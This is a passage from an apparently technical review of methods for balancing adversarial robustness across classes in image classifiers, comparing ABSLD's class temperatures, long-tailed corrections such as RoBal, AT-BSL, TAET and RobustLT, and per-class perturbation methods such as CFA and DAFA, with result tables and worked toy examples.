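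The proof assumes that the network starts by giving each class a probability of 50%, and it treats all of training as a single gradient step. Each class then contributes G · (q − 0.5) to the weight update, where q is the probability its soft label assigns to the true class and G measures how strongly the weights affect the logits of its images. Zhao and colleagues infer that G is smaller for the hard class because that class has a higher risk after training with the same q for both classes.

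With G = 1 for the easy class, G = 0.8 for the hard class and p = 0.8, the pulls are 0.30 and 0.24, a difference of 0.06. Changing the labels to 0.78 for the easy class and 0.82 for the hard class gives pulls of 0.28 and 0.256, which reduces the difference to 0.024. The pilot's labels of 0.65 and 0.95 would give pulls of 0.15 and 0.36, so the hard class would have the larger pull. The theorem excludes such cases, so it supports small adjustments but not the large ones used in the experiments.

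The argument's assumptions leave out most of what makes the problem difficult. It includes no attack and covers only one training step from an untrained network, which is weak evidence about 300 epochs. It compares only gradient sizes, so it ignores whether training on one class undoes progress on another. It also assumes one hard class and one easy class, so it can't describe cats and dogs, which are both hard.

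Measuring risk by cross-entropy causes another problem, because cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 80% on every cat image has a cross-entropy of 0.22 on cats, and one that gives it 95% has a cross-entropy of 0.05, although both classify every cat correctly. Sharper labels can therefore shrink the gap in risk between classes without correcting any errors. The equal-risk constraint has a related weakness, because softer labels can raise risk without adding errors. A student that perfectly matches a 23% label for frogs has a cross-entropy of 1.46 on them even if it always ranks frog first. Zhao and colleagues show that ABSLD greatly reduces the spread of risk between classes during training, but some of that reduction follows automatically from the change in labels, so accuracy is better evidence.

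A second theorem applies the same reasoning to temperatures. If the teacher usually gives the true class the highest probability, raising the hard class's temperature widens the gap in risk between the two classes, and raising the easy class's temperature narrows it.

### Results under AutoAttack

The next table compares ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack at 8/255. FRL is the reweighting method of Xu and colleagues, and AdaAD is another distillation method. BAT, CFA, WAT and DAFA treat classes differently through loss weights, attack settings or both. On CIFAR-100, "worst" means the average of the ten worst classes. NSD is the normalised standard deviation (lower is better).

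| Method | CIFAR-10 average | Worst | NSD | CIFAR-100 average | Worst | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.44 | 16.80 | 0.385 | 21.78 | 2.30 | 0.747 |
| TRADES | 48.17 | 25.90 | 0.350 | 23.55 | 3.20 | 0.756 |
| RSLAD | 51.25 | 25.50 | 0.304 | 26.46 | 3.70 | 0.703 |
| AdaAD | 50.91 | 24.70 | 0.322 | 26.60 | 4.20 | 0.721 |
| FRL | 46.54 | 28.10 | 0.280 | 21.10 | 2.80 | 0.721 |
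| BAT | 48.18 | 20.70 | 0.341 | 22.56 | 2.50 | 0.755 |
| CFA | 50.37 | 26.70 | 0.296 | 25.83 | 4.90 | 0.679 |
| WAT | 45.97 | 29.50 | 0.276 | 17.52 | 3.80 | 0.674 |
| DAFA | 48.05 | 29.00 | 0.297 | 25.20 | 4.00 | 0.685 |
| Fair-ARD | 47.97 | 25.10 | 0.338 | 26.15 | 3.90 | 0.713 |
| ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.00 | 0.256 | 25.39 | 5.60 | 0.601 |

ABSLD has the best worst-class accuracy and the best NSD on both datasets. The most useful comparison is with RSLAD, which uses the same teacher and the same loss without the per-class temperatures. On CIFAR-10, the temperatures raise worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lower average accuracy by 1.0. The standard deviation across classes falls from 15.6 to 12.9 points, so NSD is lower because accuracy varies less between classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes rises by 1.9 points and average accuracy falls by 1.1.

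MobileNet-v2, a smaller student, also becomes more robust on its worst classes and less robust on average, though its average drops slightly more than the larger student's. On CIFAR-10, worst-class robustness rises from 23.9% to 30.3% and average robustness falls from 50.67% to 48.71%. On CIFAR-100, robustness on the ten worst classes rises from 3.3% to 6.7% and the average falls from 26.32% to 24.57%.

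Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on the 20 worst classes together. RSLAD classifies 0.9% of the images in these classes correctly and ABSLD 2.3%, or 9 and 23 images out of 1,000. Average accuracy over all classes is 18.78% with RSLAD and 17.70% with ABSLD. Fair-ARD reaches 17.73% on average and 1.2% on the worst classes, and CFA 15.99% and 0.9%. In the 2025 version of the paper, ABSLD lowers NSD from RSLAD's 0.830 to 0.772. The conference version lists 0.425 and 0.386 for the same accuracies, so one version has the wrong scale, but ABSLD has the lower NSD in both.

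ABSLD looks better under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it beats RSLAD on the worst class by 8.0 points under PGD and by 5.5 under AutoAttack. Its average is also higher than RSLAD's under PGD, 54.50% against 54.00%, but lower under AutoAttack. Very soft labels for easy classes probably keep some logits close together, which spreads the PGD attack over many wrong classes. The difference between the two attacks casts doubt on the claim that the pilot helped hard classes without lowering the average, because the pilot used only PGD.

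However, most of the worst-class gain remains under AutoAttack, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain the rest. Against random Gaussian noise, which doesn't use gradients, ABSLD still had higher worst-class accuracy than RSLAD (54.7% vs. 49.3%) and slightly higher average accuracy (74.75% vs. 74.19%).

### How far to trust the comparison

Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, which is a concern because worst-class accuracy is based on 1,000 images. Their tests of other settings partly substitute for repeated runs. They tried starting temperatures of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and values of η from 0.05 to 0.5. All seven resulting networks had a worst-class accuracy between 29.8% and 31.0% under AutoAttack, at least 4.3 points above RSLAD's single run. ABSLD's 1.5-point lead over WAT, the best of the other methods on the worst class, could easily be chance, although ABSLD's average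 is also 4.3 points higher than WAT's.

The choice of checkpoint affects worst-class robust accuracy almost as much as the temperatures do. For every method, Zhao and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy. RSLAD's worst-class accuracy under this rule was 25.5%. Yue and colleagues reported 20.9% for RSLAD with what appears to be the same teacher and student, although the average accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points. The 5.5-point difference in Zhao and colleagues' comparison is still fair because they chose both networks by the same rule, but worst-class figures from different papers aren't comparable.

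Fair-ARD does worse in the ABSLD tables than in its own paper. Zhao and colleagues list it at 47.97% on average and 25.10% on the worst class, while Yue and colleagues report 49.13% and 29.20%, averaged over five runs. Using the figures from Yue and colleagues reduces ABSLD's lead on the worst class from 5.9 points to 1.8.

### The teacher and the temperatures

The 2025 version includes an experiment that applies class temperatures to smoothed labels without a teacher. Together with the RSLAD results, this experiment roughly separates the two effects. The figures are average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

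| | Same treatment for every class | Temperature for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed labels, no teacher | 47.16 average, 18.00 worst | 46.09 average, 25.70 worst |
| Teacher's labels | 51.25 average, 25.50 worst | 50.25 average, 31.00 worst |

The temperatures raise worst-class accuracy by 7.7 points without a teacher and by 5.5 with one, and lower average accuracy by about one point in both cases. The teacher raises worst-class accuracy by 7.5 points without the temperatures and by 5.3 with them, and raises average accuracy by about four points. Together they raise worst-class accuracy by 13 points, and each accounts for roughly half of that gain.

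Besides using the teacher's labels, RSLAD also trains on clean images and uses a different loss to generate its attacks, so some of its four points may come from those two differences.

The student's evenness across classes doesn't simply come from its teacher. Yue and colleagues' percentages imply that their own teacher classified only about 23% of cats correctly under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues' teacher was the same type of network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, and had 53.08% average robust accuracy. The ABSLD student's average was three points lower, but if its teacher's accuracy on the weakest class was also about 23%, the student did about eight points better there.

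It is less clear whether temperatures work better than class weights. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding Fair-ARD's weights to RSLAD left the worst class at 25.4%, while temperatures raised it to 31.0%. They conclude that changing the labels works better. But they tuned ABSLD's settings on the same student used in this comparison, while Yue and colleagues tuned Fair-ARD's weights only for ARD, where the gain was 12 points. Yue and colleagues suggested that tuning the weights for other methods could bring further improvement.

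The ABSLD paper also argues that soft labels reduce overfitting, and shows that the difference in cross-entropy between training and test images is smaller for ABSLD than for a reweighting method. But a less confident network has a smaller difference almost by construction, because its cross-entropy is lower on each test image it gets wrong. The difference in accuracy would be a better measure of overfitting.

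### Fixed temperatures

To test whether the temperatures need to adapt, Zhao and colleagues fixed them at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones throughout training.

| Temperatures | Average | Worst class | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 50.25 | 31.00 | 0.256 |
| Fixed at 0.5 and 5 | 45.34 | 24.40 | 0.251 |

The fixed temperatures lower average accuracy by 4.9 points and worst-class accuracy by 6.6 points, which puts worst-class accuracy below that of RSLAD with no class temperatures. The fixed version still has a slightly better NSD, because the standard deviation across its classes is 11.4 points rather than 12.9.

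The earlier example suggests why fixed temperatures did so badly. If the labels are 86% for cat and 23% for frog, then by the averaging argument each cat counts almost six times as much as each frog. The pilot's labels, which did help, made each cat count about one and a half times as much.

So the experiment shows that adaptive temperatures beat these two extreme values, but not that temperatures must adapt. Fixed values of about 0.7 and 1.3, in line with the pilot, would have been a better comparison. Adaptation is still more practical on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where choosing a temperature for each class by hand would take much more work.

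### Adding weights and larger perturbations

The 2025 version combines ABSLD with two other ways to favour hard classes. One is a weight for each class, which stays between 0.83 and 2.5. It follows the same rule as the temperature but with the sign reversed, so it rises when the class has above-average risk.

The other is a perturbation limit for each class. It depends on how much the attack raises the class's risk above its clean risk, compared with the average class. If the attack adds 0.3 more to the risk for cats than it does on average, one update raises the cats' limit from the usual 8/255 to about 8.3/255. Later updates can raise it to at most 16/255, while the limit for easy classes can fall only to 7.84/255. All tests still use 8/255.

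| Method | Average | Worst class | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.00 | 0.256 |
| With class weights | 49.96 | 31.80 | 0.241 |
| With class weights and perturbation limits | 49.17 | 35.00 | 0.232 |

The weights add 0.8 points to the worst class, which is within the noise of a single run. One would also expect a small gain if weights and temperatures move the same boundaries. The perturbation limits add another 3.2 points. Compared with RSLAD, the full combination gains 9.5 points on the worst class and loses 2.1 on average.

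Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that methods based on labels and methods based on training images support each other. To establish that, they would also need to train a network using RSLAD with the weights and perturbation limits but with every temperature set to 1. If that network also reached about 35% on its worst class, the temperatures would add nothing to the effect of the weights and limits.

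## Class-dependent temperature when some classes have few images

ABSLD sets each class's temperature based on the student's errors. An older method uses the number of training images in the class instead. It is meant for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images.

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10-LT, a subset of CIFAR-10 in which class sizes shrink by a constant factor from each class to the next, starting with airplanes and ending with trucks. When the largest class is 50 times the size of the smallest (an imbalance ratio of 50), it has 5,000 airplanes, 3,237 cars, 1,357 cats and 100 trucks. Airplanes and cars make up 59% of the roughly 14,000 images.

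### Why rare classes lose most

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) explains the problem with a toy model like the one in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, but with two equally wide clouds. Their centres lie at +η and −η in each of n coordinates, and the common class has r times as many images. The boundary with the fewest errors lies closer to the rare class, because mistakes on that class add less to the total. Guarding against perturbations of size ε again effectively brings the centres closer together, which here pushes the boundary further towards the rare class. The shift is ln r / (2√n · η) for ordinary training and ln r / (2√n · (η − ε)) for adversarial training.

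With n = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 5, adversarial training lowers robust error on the common class from 10% to 3% but raises it on the rare class from 45% to 67%. Total robust error still falls, from 16% to 14%. With equal class sizes the two boundaries coincide, so adversarial training harms neither class in this model.

Cho and colleagues saw the same reversal on CIFAR-10-LT with a small perturbation limit of 2/255, where an ordinary network was more robust on the rare class than an adversarially trained one. At the usual 8/255 and an imbalance ratio of 50, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training classified 29.3% of all test images correctly under PGD-20, but only 1.0% of trucks. Trucks are an easy class when every class has 5,000 images. Tian and colleagues measured 66.8% robust accuracy on them in that setting.

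A smaller dataset alone doesn't produce this pattern. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained one network on CIFAR-10-LT and another on the same total number of images divided equally among the classes. Compared with a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, the balanced network lost accuracy fairly evenly across classes. The long-tailed network lost the most accuracy on the rare classes, while its common classes became more robust than in the network trained on the full dataset.

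### A temperature from the image count

If class i has n_i training images and the largest class has n_max, the formula that Wu and colleagues took from earlier work on ordinary training is

T_i = (n_max / n_i)^γ

The training loss divides the logit of class i by T_i, but the trained network uses its logits without this division. Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.3. When the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest, this gives T = 1 for airplanes, 1.48 for cats and 3.23 for trucks.

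The higher temperature lowers the probability that the softmax assigns to trucks during training, so the network has to learn a larger truck logit. The main alternative is a class-dependent bias, or balanced softmax, which adds τ · log n_i to each logit during training. This raises the logits of common classes more than those of rare ones. The table shows both methods applied to a truck picture with a truck logit of 5 and an airplane logit of 2, with τ = 1 and the other classes ignored.

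| Training loss | Truck | Airplane | Truck's lead | Truck's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 95% |
| Temperature | 1.55 | 2.00 | −0.45 | 39% |
| Bias | 9.61 | 10.52 | −0.91 | 29% |

Under the ordinary loss, further training on this truck picture would change little. With the temperature, the truck logit would have to reach 6.5 just to equal the airplane logit in the loss, and that is a lead of 4.5 without the temperature. The effect is the opposite for an airplane picture with the logits reversed, whose lead in the loss grows from 3 to 4.4. Both effects move the boundary away from the trucks.

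Doubling the logits to 10 and 4 satisfies the bias correction, which requires a fixed lead of 3.9. The temperature correction requires a ratio between the logits, which doubling doesn't change, so the truck is still behind by 0.9. A network therefore can't cancel the effect of class-dependent temperatures by scaling up all its logits, as it can with a single T shared by every class.

However, the ratio only works as intended when the logits are positive. If the truck logit is −1 and the airplane logit is −3, dividing by the temperatures increases the truck's lead from 2 to 2.7, which relaxes the demand on the rare class.

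In ordinary training, the bias usually does better than the temperature. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) attributes this to the temperature needing longer training, and reports that the temperature matches or beats the bias when trained long enough. The paper's own loss combines the two corrections and doesn't seem to need the extra training. Long training is harder to use in adversarial training, where robust accuracy often peaks early and then falls.

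Class temperatures may also have a limit that more training can't overcome. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) analyses a simplified model of ordinary training and constructs cases of very strong imbalance in which no choice of class temperatures brings the worst class's error much below 50%. In the same cases, a margin correction brings that error close to zero.

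### In the attack, the training loss or both

Wu and colleagues combined these corrections with adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, using a WideResNet-34-10. In their supplement, they compare applying the corrections in the attack, in the training loss, and in both. Besides temperature and bias, they test a margin, which subtracts a larger number from the true class's logit when that class is rare, and reweighting, which gives images of rare classes more weight. Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack, in that order. They used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks because they found that the others added few errors.

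| Correction | Attack only | Training loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 63.98 / 26.89 / 25.96 | 72.93 / 30.71 / 29.45 | 72.70 / 28.26 / 27.21 |
| Bias | 64.09 / 27.27 / 27.31 | 71.33 / 29.25 / 27.82 | 73.00 / 29.67 / 28.28 |
| Margin | 61.27 / 28.22 / 28.23 | 60.70 / 28.04 / 26.75 | 60.79 / 28.13 / 26.97 |
| Reweighting | 66.77 / 22.15 / 21.07 | 62.76 / 32.76 / 27.77 | 62.78 / 33.32 / 27.94 |

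Without correction, the figures are 62.29 / 28.14 / 26.78. Using the temperature only in the attack raises clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8. Using it only in the training loss raises clean accuracy by 10.6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7. Using it in both keeps nearly all the clean gain but loses most of the robust gain.

The gradient suggests why. With a separate temperature for each class, the attack follows

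∇L = Σ_{j≠y} p_j · ( ∇z_j / T_j − ∇z_y / T_y )

where p_j is the probability of class j after the division. On a truck picture, this attack raises the airplane logit at full strength but lowers the truck logit at less than a third of that strength. The finished network compares undivided logits, so the perturbed images push towards a boundary that it won't have. The bias changes only how much weight each wrong class gets, and the attack still works on plain differences between logits. That may be why adding the bias to the attack did no harm.

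The margin row gives a rough idea of how much of this could be chance. A margin changes only the true class's logit, so it doesn't affect the weights of the wrong classes or the direction of PGD. If the code follows the published formula, a margin in the attack changes nothing, and the network should match the uncorrected one. The two differ by 1.0 points on clean images and 1.5 under AutoAttack, which looks more like the difference between two training runs than the benefit to robustness that Wu and colleagues see. Temperature in the attack alone has effects of similar size, 1.7 points on clean images and 0.8 under AutoAttack, which could also be chance. The 2.2-point loss from adding it to the attack is somewhat less likely to be chance, and the 10.6-point clean gain is far outside this range.

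Reweighting the attack lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.7 points. This needs another explanation, because a class weight only scales the whole gradient, and the sign step discards that scale. Wu and colleagues' version also includes a focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. Elsewhere in the study, they apply that loss to each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If they did the same here, it would change the direction of the attack.

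Wu and colleagues also tested the corrections in the training loss with batches of 64 images instead of 128. The temperature again raised clean accuracy by about 11 points, from 62.33% to 73.11%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.15% to 28.62%. The bias reached 30.55% under AutoAttack, so which method is more robust depends on the batch size. The temperature's gain in clean accuracy is reliable, but its gain in robust accuracy could be anywhere from half a point to nearly three.

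None of these figures are broken down by class. The extra clean accuracy probably comes mostly from rare classes, but the share of the robust accuracy gain that comes from trucks is unknown.

A class-dependent temperature can also be applied to a trained network. Wu and colleagues divided each logit by n_i^0.3, which is about 13 for airplanes and 4 for trucks. Clean accuracy rose to 73.84% without retraining, so most of the benefit on clean images seems to come from moving the decision boundaries. Accuracy under PGD rose from 29.30% to 39.05%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged at 28.23%. PGD accuracy rose because dividing every logit by 4 or more made PGD's direction more diffuse.

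### RoBal's margins

Wu and colleagues' own method, RoBal, uses no class-dependent temperature. Like hypersphere embedding, it normalises the last layer, so the network compares classes only by cosine. In an ordinary last layer, rare classes tend to have shorter vectors and therefore smaller logits. A class-dependent temperature can counter this by making the network lengthen those vectors, but RoBal removes the lengths, so it has to correct the imbalance another way.

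RoBal multiplies the cosines by 10 in the training loss, equivalent to T = 0.1 for every class, and adds margins that depend on image counts. With the settings Wu and colleagues use to favour robustness, a truck picture's cosine with truck must exceed its cosine with airplane by 0.69 for the two classes to score equally in the loss. For an airplane picture, the two classes score equally when its cosine with truck is 0.37 higher than its cosine with airplane. The training loss also includes a TRADES-like term. The attack uses plain cross-entropy on the cosines, without margins.

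RoBal reached 74.51% accuracy on clean images and 32.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 62.33% and 28.15% for standard adversarial training. In a later test by Cho and colleagues with the same architecture and imbalance ratio, RoBal did worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, with 25.72% compared with 29.43%. They used the checkpoint that did best under PGD. RoBal scored 32.82% under PGD in that test, and a 7-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack is typical of networks with small logits.

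### Long-tailed methods in 2025 and 2026

The bias became the standard correction rather than the temperature. AT-BSL (2024) simplifies RoBal to standard adversarial training with the bias in the training loss and an ordinary attack. Most newer methods build on AT-BSL or are compared with it, and none of those described below sets a temperature by class.

Cho and colleagues add a teacher network, which they adversarially train for 30 epochs on a balanced dataset made by repeating images of rare classes and dropping images of common ones. They then train a second network of the same size on the full long-tailed data with the bias, and also train it to match the teacher's outputs. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50. The truck columns use PGD-20, at the checkpoint with the best average and at the end of training.

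| Method | All classes, AutoAttack | Trucks, best checkpoint | Trucks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 27.57 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| RoBal | 28.83 | 33.1 | 15.9 |
| AT-BSL | 32.27 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| Self-distillation | 34.32 | 36.9 | 36.2 |

Cho and colleagues measured their headline gain of 20.3 points on the rare class, trucks, at the end of training, when the older methods had lost much of their robustness. At the best checkpoints, self-distillation leads RoBal by 3.8 points. This may understate its advantage, since PGD makes RoBal look more robust than it is, but there are no AutoAttack results for trucks alone. On the ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, self-distillation reached 17.9% robust accuracy at the best checkpoints, compared with 12.4% for AT-BSL.

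*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses measured losses instead of image counts. Wang, Guo and colleagues noticed that AT-BSL did badly on cats as well as on the rarest classes, although cats are the fourth most common class. TAET starts with 40 epochs of plain cross-entropy. It then computes the average loss L_c of each class on perturbed images and minimises the sum of three terms: the mean of the L_c, their variance, and the sum of the squares of each class's share of the total. The last two terms grow when some classes have much higher losses than others, however many images those classes have.

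With a ratio of 10, TAET reached 30.57% class-averaged accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.26% for AT-BSL. Under PGD-20, accuracy rose from 19% to 27% on trucks and from 21.7% to about 36% on ships, but only from 23.0% to 23.7% on dogs. These percentages are consistent with a long-tailed test set that has only 100 trucks, in which case the gain on trucks is eight images. On DermaMNIST, a naturally imbalanced set of skin images, TAET beat AT-BSL by only 0.7 points under AutoAttack.

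RobustLT changes the size of the perturbation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give class i the training limit

ε_i = ε · [ 1 − a + a · √(log K_i) / m ], with K_i = n_max / n_i

where m is the average of √(log K_i) over the training images, so that the average limit stays at ε. With the usual 8/255, a ratio of 50 and their setting of a = 0.3, the limit is 5.6/255 for airplanes, 9.8/255 for cats and 12.9/255 for trucks. The limits also start at zero and grow over the first 80% of training. Stronger perturbations push rare images further towards the common classes, and training on them moves the boundary back.

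RobustLT can be added to other methods. On CIFAR-10-LT with a WideResNet-28-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.15% to 27.49% for standard adversarial training, from 28.92% to 31.03% for RoBal and from 34.57% to 37.49% for AT-BSL. Zhang and colleagues averaged these results over three randomly drawn datasets. TAET alone scored only 27.88% in the same test, well below AT-BSL, but AT-BSL also used stronger data augmentation.

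At an imbalance ratio of 100, adding RobustLT to AT-BSL raised accuracy under PGD-20 on the eight rarest classes from 26.4% to 32.3%. The averages imply that accuracy on the other two classes, airplanes and cars, fell from about 69% to 67%. This left a gap of about 35 points. Tian and colleagues' network, trained on the same number of images per class, averaged 68% on airplanes and cars and 48% on the other eight classes, so more than half of the gap would probably exist without any imbalance.

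In August 2026, Zhao, Min and colleagues, in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, proposed using information about which class the network mistakes for which. They give vulnerable classes more weight and add margins between the classes that the network confuses, and they report consistent gains over existing methods. They also suspect that the inner maximisation amplifies the bias towards common classes, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy was lower when the temperature was used in the attack.

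### Classes of equal size

When every class has the same number of images, n_max / n_i is 1 for every class, so every temperature is 1 and the method has no effect. The bias adds the same constant to every logit, RoBal's margins become identical, and RobustLT has no differences in class size to use. TAET's loss still applies because it depends on errors rather than image counts.

Using a higher temperature for a weak class could still work if the temperature depended on something other than image count, such as the class's robust accuracy during training. Giving cats T = 1.5 and trucks T = 1 in the training loss would move the boundary between them in favour of cats, by the same mechanism that helps trucks in CIFAR-10-LT. Wu and colleagues' comparison suggests not using such a temperature in the attack.

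Some evidence suggests that shifting boundaries can help a hard class. Wu and colleagues observed that cats did better in the long-tailed network than in one trained on equal classes, even though the long-tailed data had far fewer cats. Cats outnumber each of the six rarest classes in that data, which biases the network's predictions towards cats. A correction based on class counts removes this advantage, since it gives trucks a temperature of 3.23 and cats only 1.48.

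The benefit is unlikely to be as large when classes have equal numbers of images. A long-tailed network is biased towards common classes beyond what the images justify, so removing that bias greatly improves accuracy on rare classes in a balanced test set and only slightly reduces it on common ones. With equal classes there is no such bias to remove, and moving a boundary to classify more cats correctly is likely to cause errors in another class. Treating cats and dogs the same way would also leave the boundary between them roughly where it was, as with the smoothed labels in ABSLD's pilot experiment.

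## Changing attack strength or target class instead of temperature

A temperature in the training attack changes how strong the attack is on each class and which wrong class it tends to target. Several training methods change one or both of these directly. Their results for each class give some idea of what a temperature could do, although the methods don't all change the attack in the same direction.

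| Method | Training attack on hard classes | Wrong class the attack aims at |
|---|---|---|
| CFA | Smaller perturbations | Untargeted |
| BAT | Stops at the first error, so usually weaker | Untargeted, but the training loss rewards even predictions |
| FAIR-TAT | Smaller perturbations | Random, favouring classes that attract many errors |
| DAFA | Larger perturbations | Untargeted |
| TRIX | Larger perturbations | Untargeted for hard classes, random for easy ones |

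### Larger perturbations for every class

*On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) found a conflict between average robustness and balance across classes. According to the summary in *DAFA*, the conflict worsens as the training perturbations get larger.

The toy model of a wide (hard) and a narrow (easy) class shows how this can happen. The table applies the formulas in *DAFA* to invented numbers. The class centres lie at 1.5 and −1.5 in each of four coordinates, and the hard class is twice as wide as the easy one. Every row uses a test perturbation of 0.5.

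| Training perturbation, hard class | Training perturbation, easy class | Robust error, hard class | Robust error, easy class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 18.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 17.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.8% | 12.3% |

Increasing the perturbation for both classes from 0.25 to 1 widens the gap from 2.4 points to 17.6. The gap also depends on the difference between the two perturbations. In the last row, the hard class gets the larger perturbation and has the lower error.

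Temperature can change only how effectively the attack uses the perturbation, not the perturbation's size. When Tian and colleagues lowered T in their test attack, accuracy fell most on hard classes, so a low T in training might act like a larger perturbation on those classes, as in the last row. A high T would act more like the fourth row.

The toy model is only a rough guide, because width doesn't seem to make a class hard in practice. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, *DAFA* found that a class's robust accuracy rose with its average distance from the other classes but showed no clear relation to its width.

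### Smaller perturbations for hard classes

Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), which Wei, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the finding that strong training attacks harm hard classes. It gives each class its own perturbation limit. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, reuse the rule, which for class k is

ε_k = (λ + r_k) · ε

where r_k is the class's robust accuracy on training images and λ is 0.5 in their experiments. With the usual ε of 8/255, a class with 25% robust accuracy gets a limit of 6/255, and a class with 70% gets 9.6/255. The test uses 8/255 for every class.

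CFA also averages the network's weights during training, leaving out snapshots that do badly on their worst class. It can also set the TRADES weight β separately for each class. A large β for the worst class lowered clean accuracy without making that class more robust, and *DAFA* reports the same result.

The toy model predicts that CFA's rule will hurt the hard class, as in the fourth row of the table above. But it assumes that training finds the best boundary for whatever attack is used. A real network may be unable to fit strong attacks on cat pictures at all, and could then learn more from milder ones.

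In the tests in *DAFA*, CFA raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.80% with TRADES to 50.78%, and worst-class robust accuracy from 21.31% to 27.62%. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the perturbation sizes, because CFA also averages weights, which often improves robustness by itself. DAFA's average robust accuracy also rose to about CFA's level when the experiments added a form of weight averaging.

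### DAFA: moving weight between similar classes

Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA) gives hard classes larger perturbations and more weight in the loss. It offsets these increases by reducing both, mainly for the classes that resemble the hard ones.

Two experiments support holding back similar classes in particular. *DAFA* trained networks on only five classes at a time. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy when the other four were bird, deer, dog and horse, but the highest when they were airplane, car, ship and truck. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* retrained on CIFAR-10 with four classes removed. Removing bird, cat, deer and dog raised worst-class robust accuracy from 18.8% to 50.7%, while removing car, frog, ship and truck, which are easy classes that don't look like cats, raised it only to 19.5%.

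DAFA first trains normally for 70 of its 110 epochs. It then computes p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j on attacked images of class i, and sets a weight for each class once:

W_i = 1 + λ · Σ_{j≠i} m_ij

- m_ij = p_i(j) · p_j(j) if class i is harder than class j, meaning p_i(i) < p_j(j)
- m_ij = −p_j(i) · p_i(i) if class i is easier than class j

λ controls the size of the adjustment and is 1 for CIFAR-10. Each pair of classes adds to one class's weight and subtracts the same amount from the other's, so the average weight stays at 1.

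Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives attacked cat pictures an average of 35% for cat, 20% for dog and 3% for truck. It gives attacked dog pictures 45% for dog and attacked truck pictures 65% for truck. Cat is harder than dog, so a weight of 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 moves from dog to cat. Only 0.03 × 0.65, or about 0.02, moves from truck to cat, although truck is easier to classify than dog. Counting only cat and dog, cat's weight becomes 1.09 and dog's 0.91.

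For an image of class y, the loss in the remaining epochs is

W_y · CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) ), with x′ within W_y · ε of x

In the example, the perturbation limit would be about 8.7/255 for cats and 7.3/255 for dogs. The table shows what each part contributes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The test is adaptive AutoAttack, which is a separate attack from AutoAttack. It adapts its starting points and stops attacking images it seems unlikely to break.

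| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.80 | 21.31 |
| DAFA, perturbation size only | 49.51 | 23.64 |
| DAFA, loss weight only | 49.41 | 28.10 |
| DAFA, both | 49.05 | 30.53 |

The full method raised worst-class accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. These figures are averages over 15 snapshots from three training runs, and the worst-class standard deviation is about one point. Changing only the perturbation size raised worst-class accuracy by 2.3 points, while changing only the loss weight raised it by 6.8. On a WideResNet-28, these gains were 2.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. A slightly stronger training attack on hard classes therefore helped a little, and a lower temperature for those classes might have a similar effect.

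Worst-class accuracy rose less on the other datasets, from 7.73% to 10.73% on STL-10 and from 1.33% to 2.33% on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 100 test images. Computing the weights after 10 epochs instead of 70 made little difference, and accuracy on the worst class of CIFAR-10 was still 29.59%.

CFA and DAFA both raise worst-class accuracy, but they change perturbation size in opposite directions. Only DAFA's published comparisons isolate the effect of this change, so the evidence for larger perturbations on hard classes is somewhat stronger than the evidence for smaller ones. The size of the adjustments could also partly explain the disagreement. DAFA makes small adjustments late in training, whereas CFA's rule can give a car picture a perturbation 60% larger than a cat picture's. Settling the question would require an experiment that reverses DAFA's perturbation sizes and keeps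 everything else the same.

### BAT: even predictions near the boundary

Balance adversarial training (BAT) is based on the observations that the network misclassifies images from hard classes after fewer attack steps, and that the resulting errors fall mostly into a few classes.

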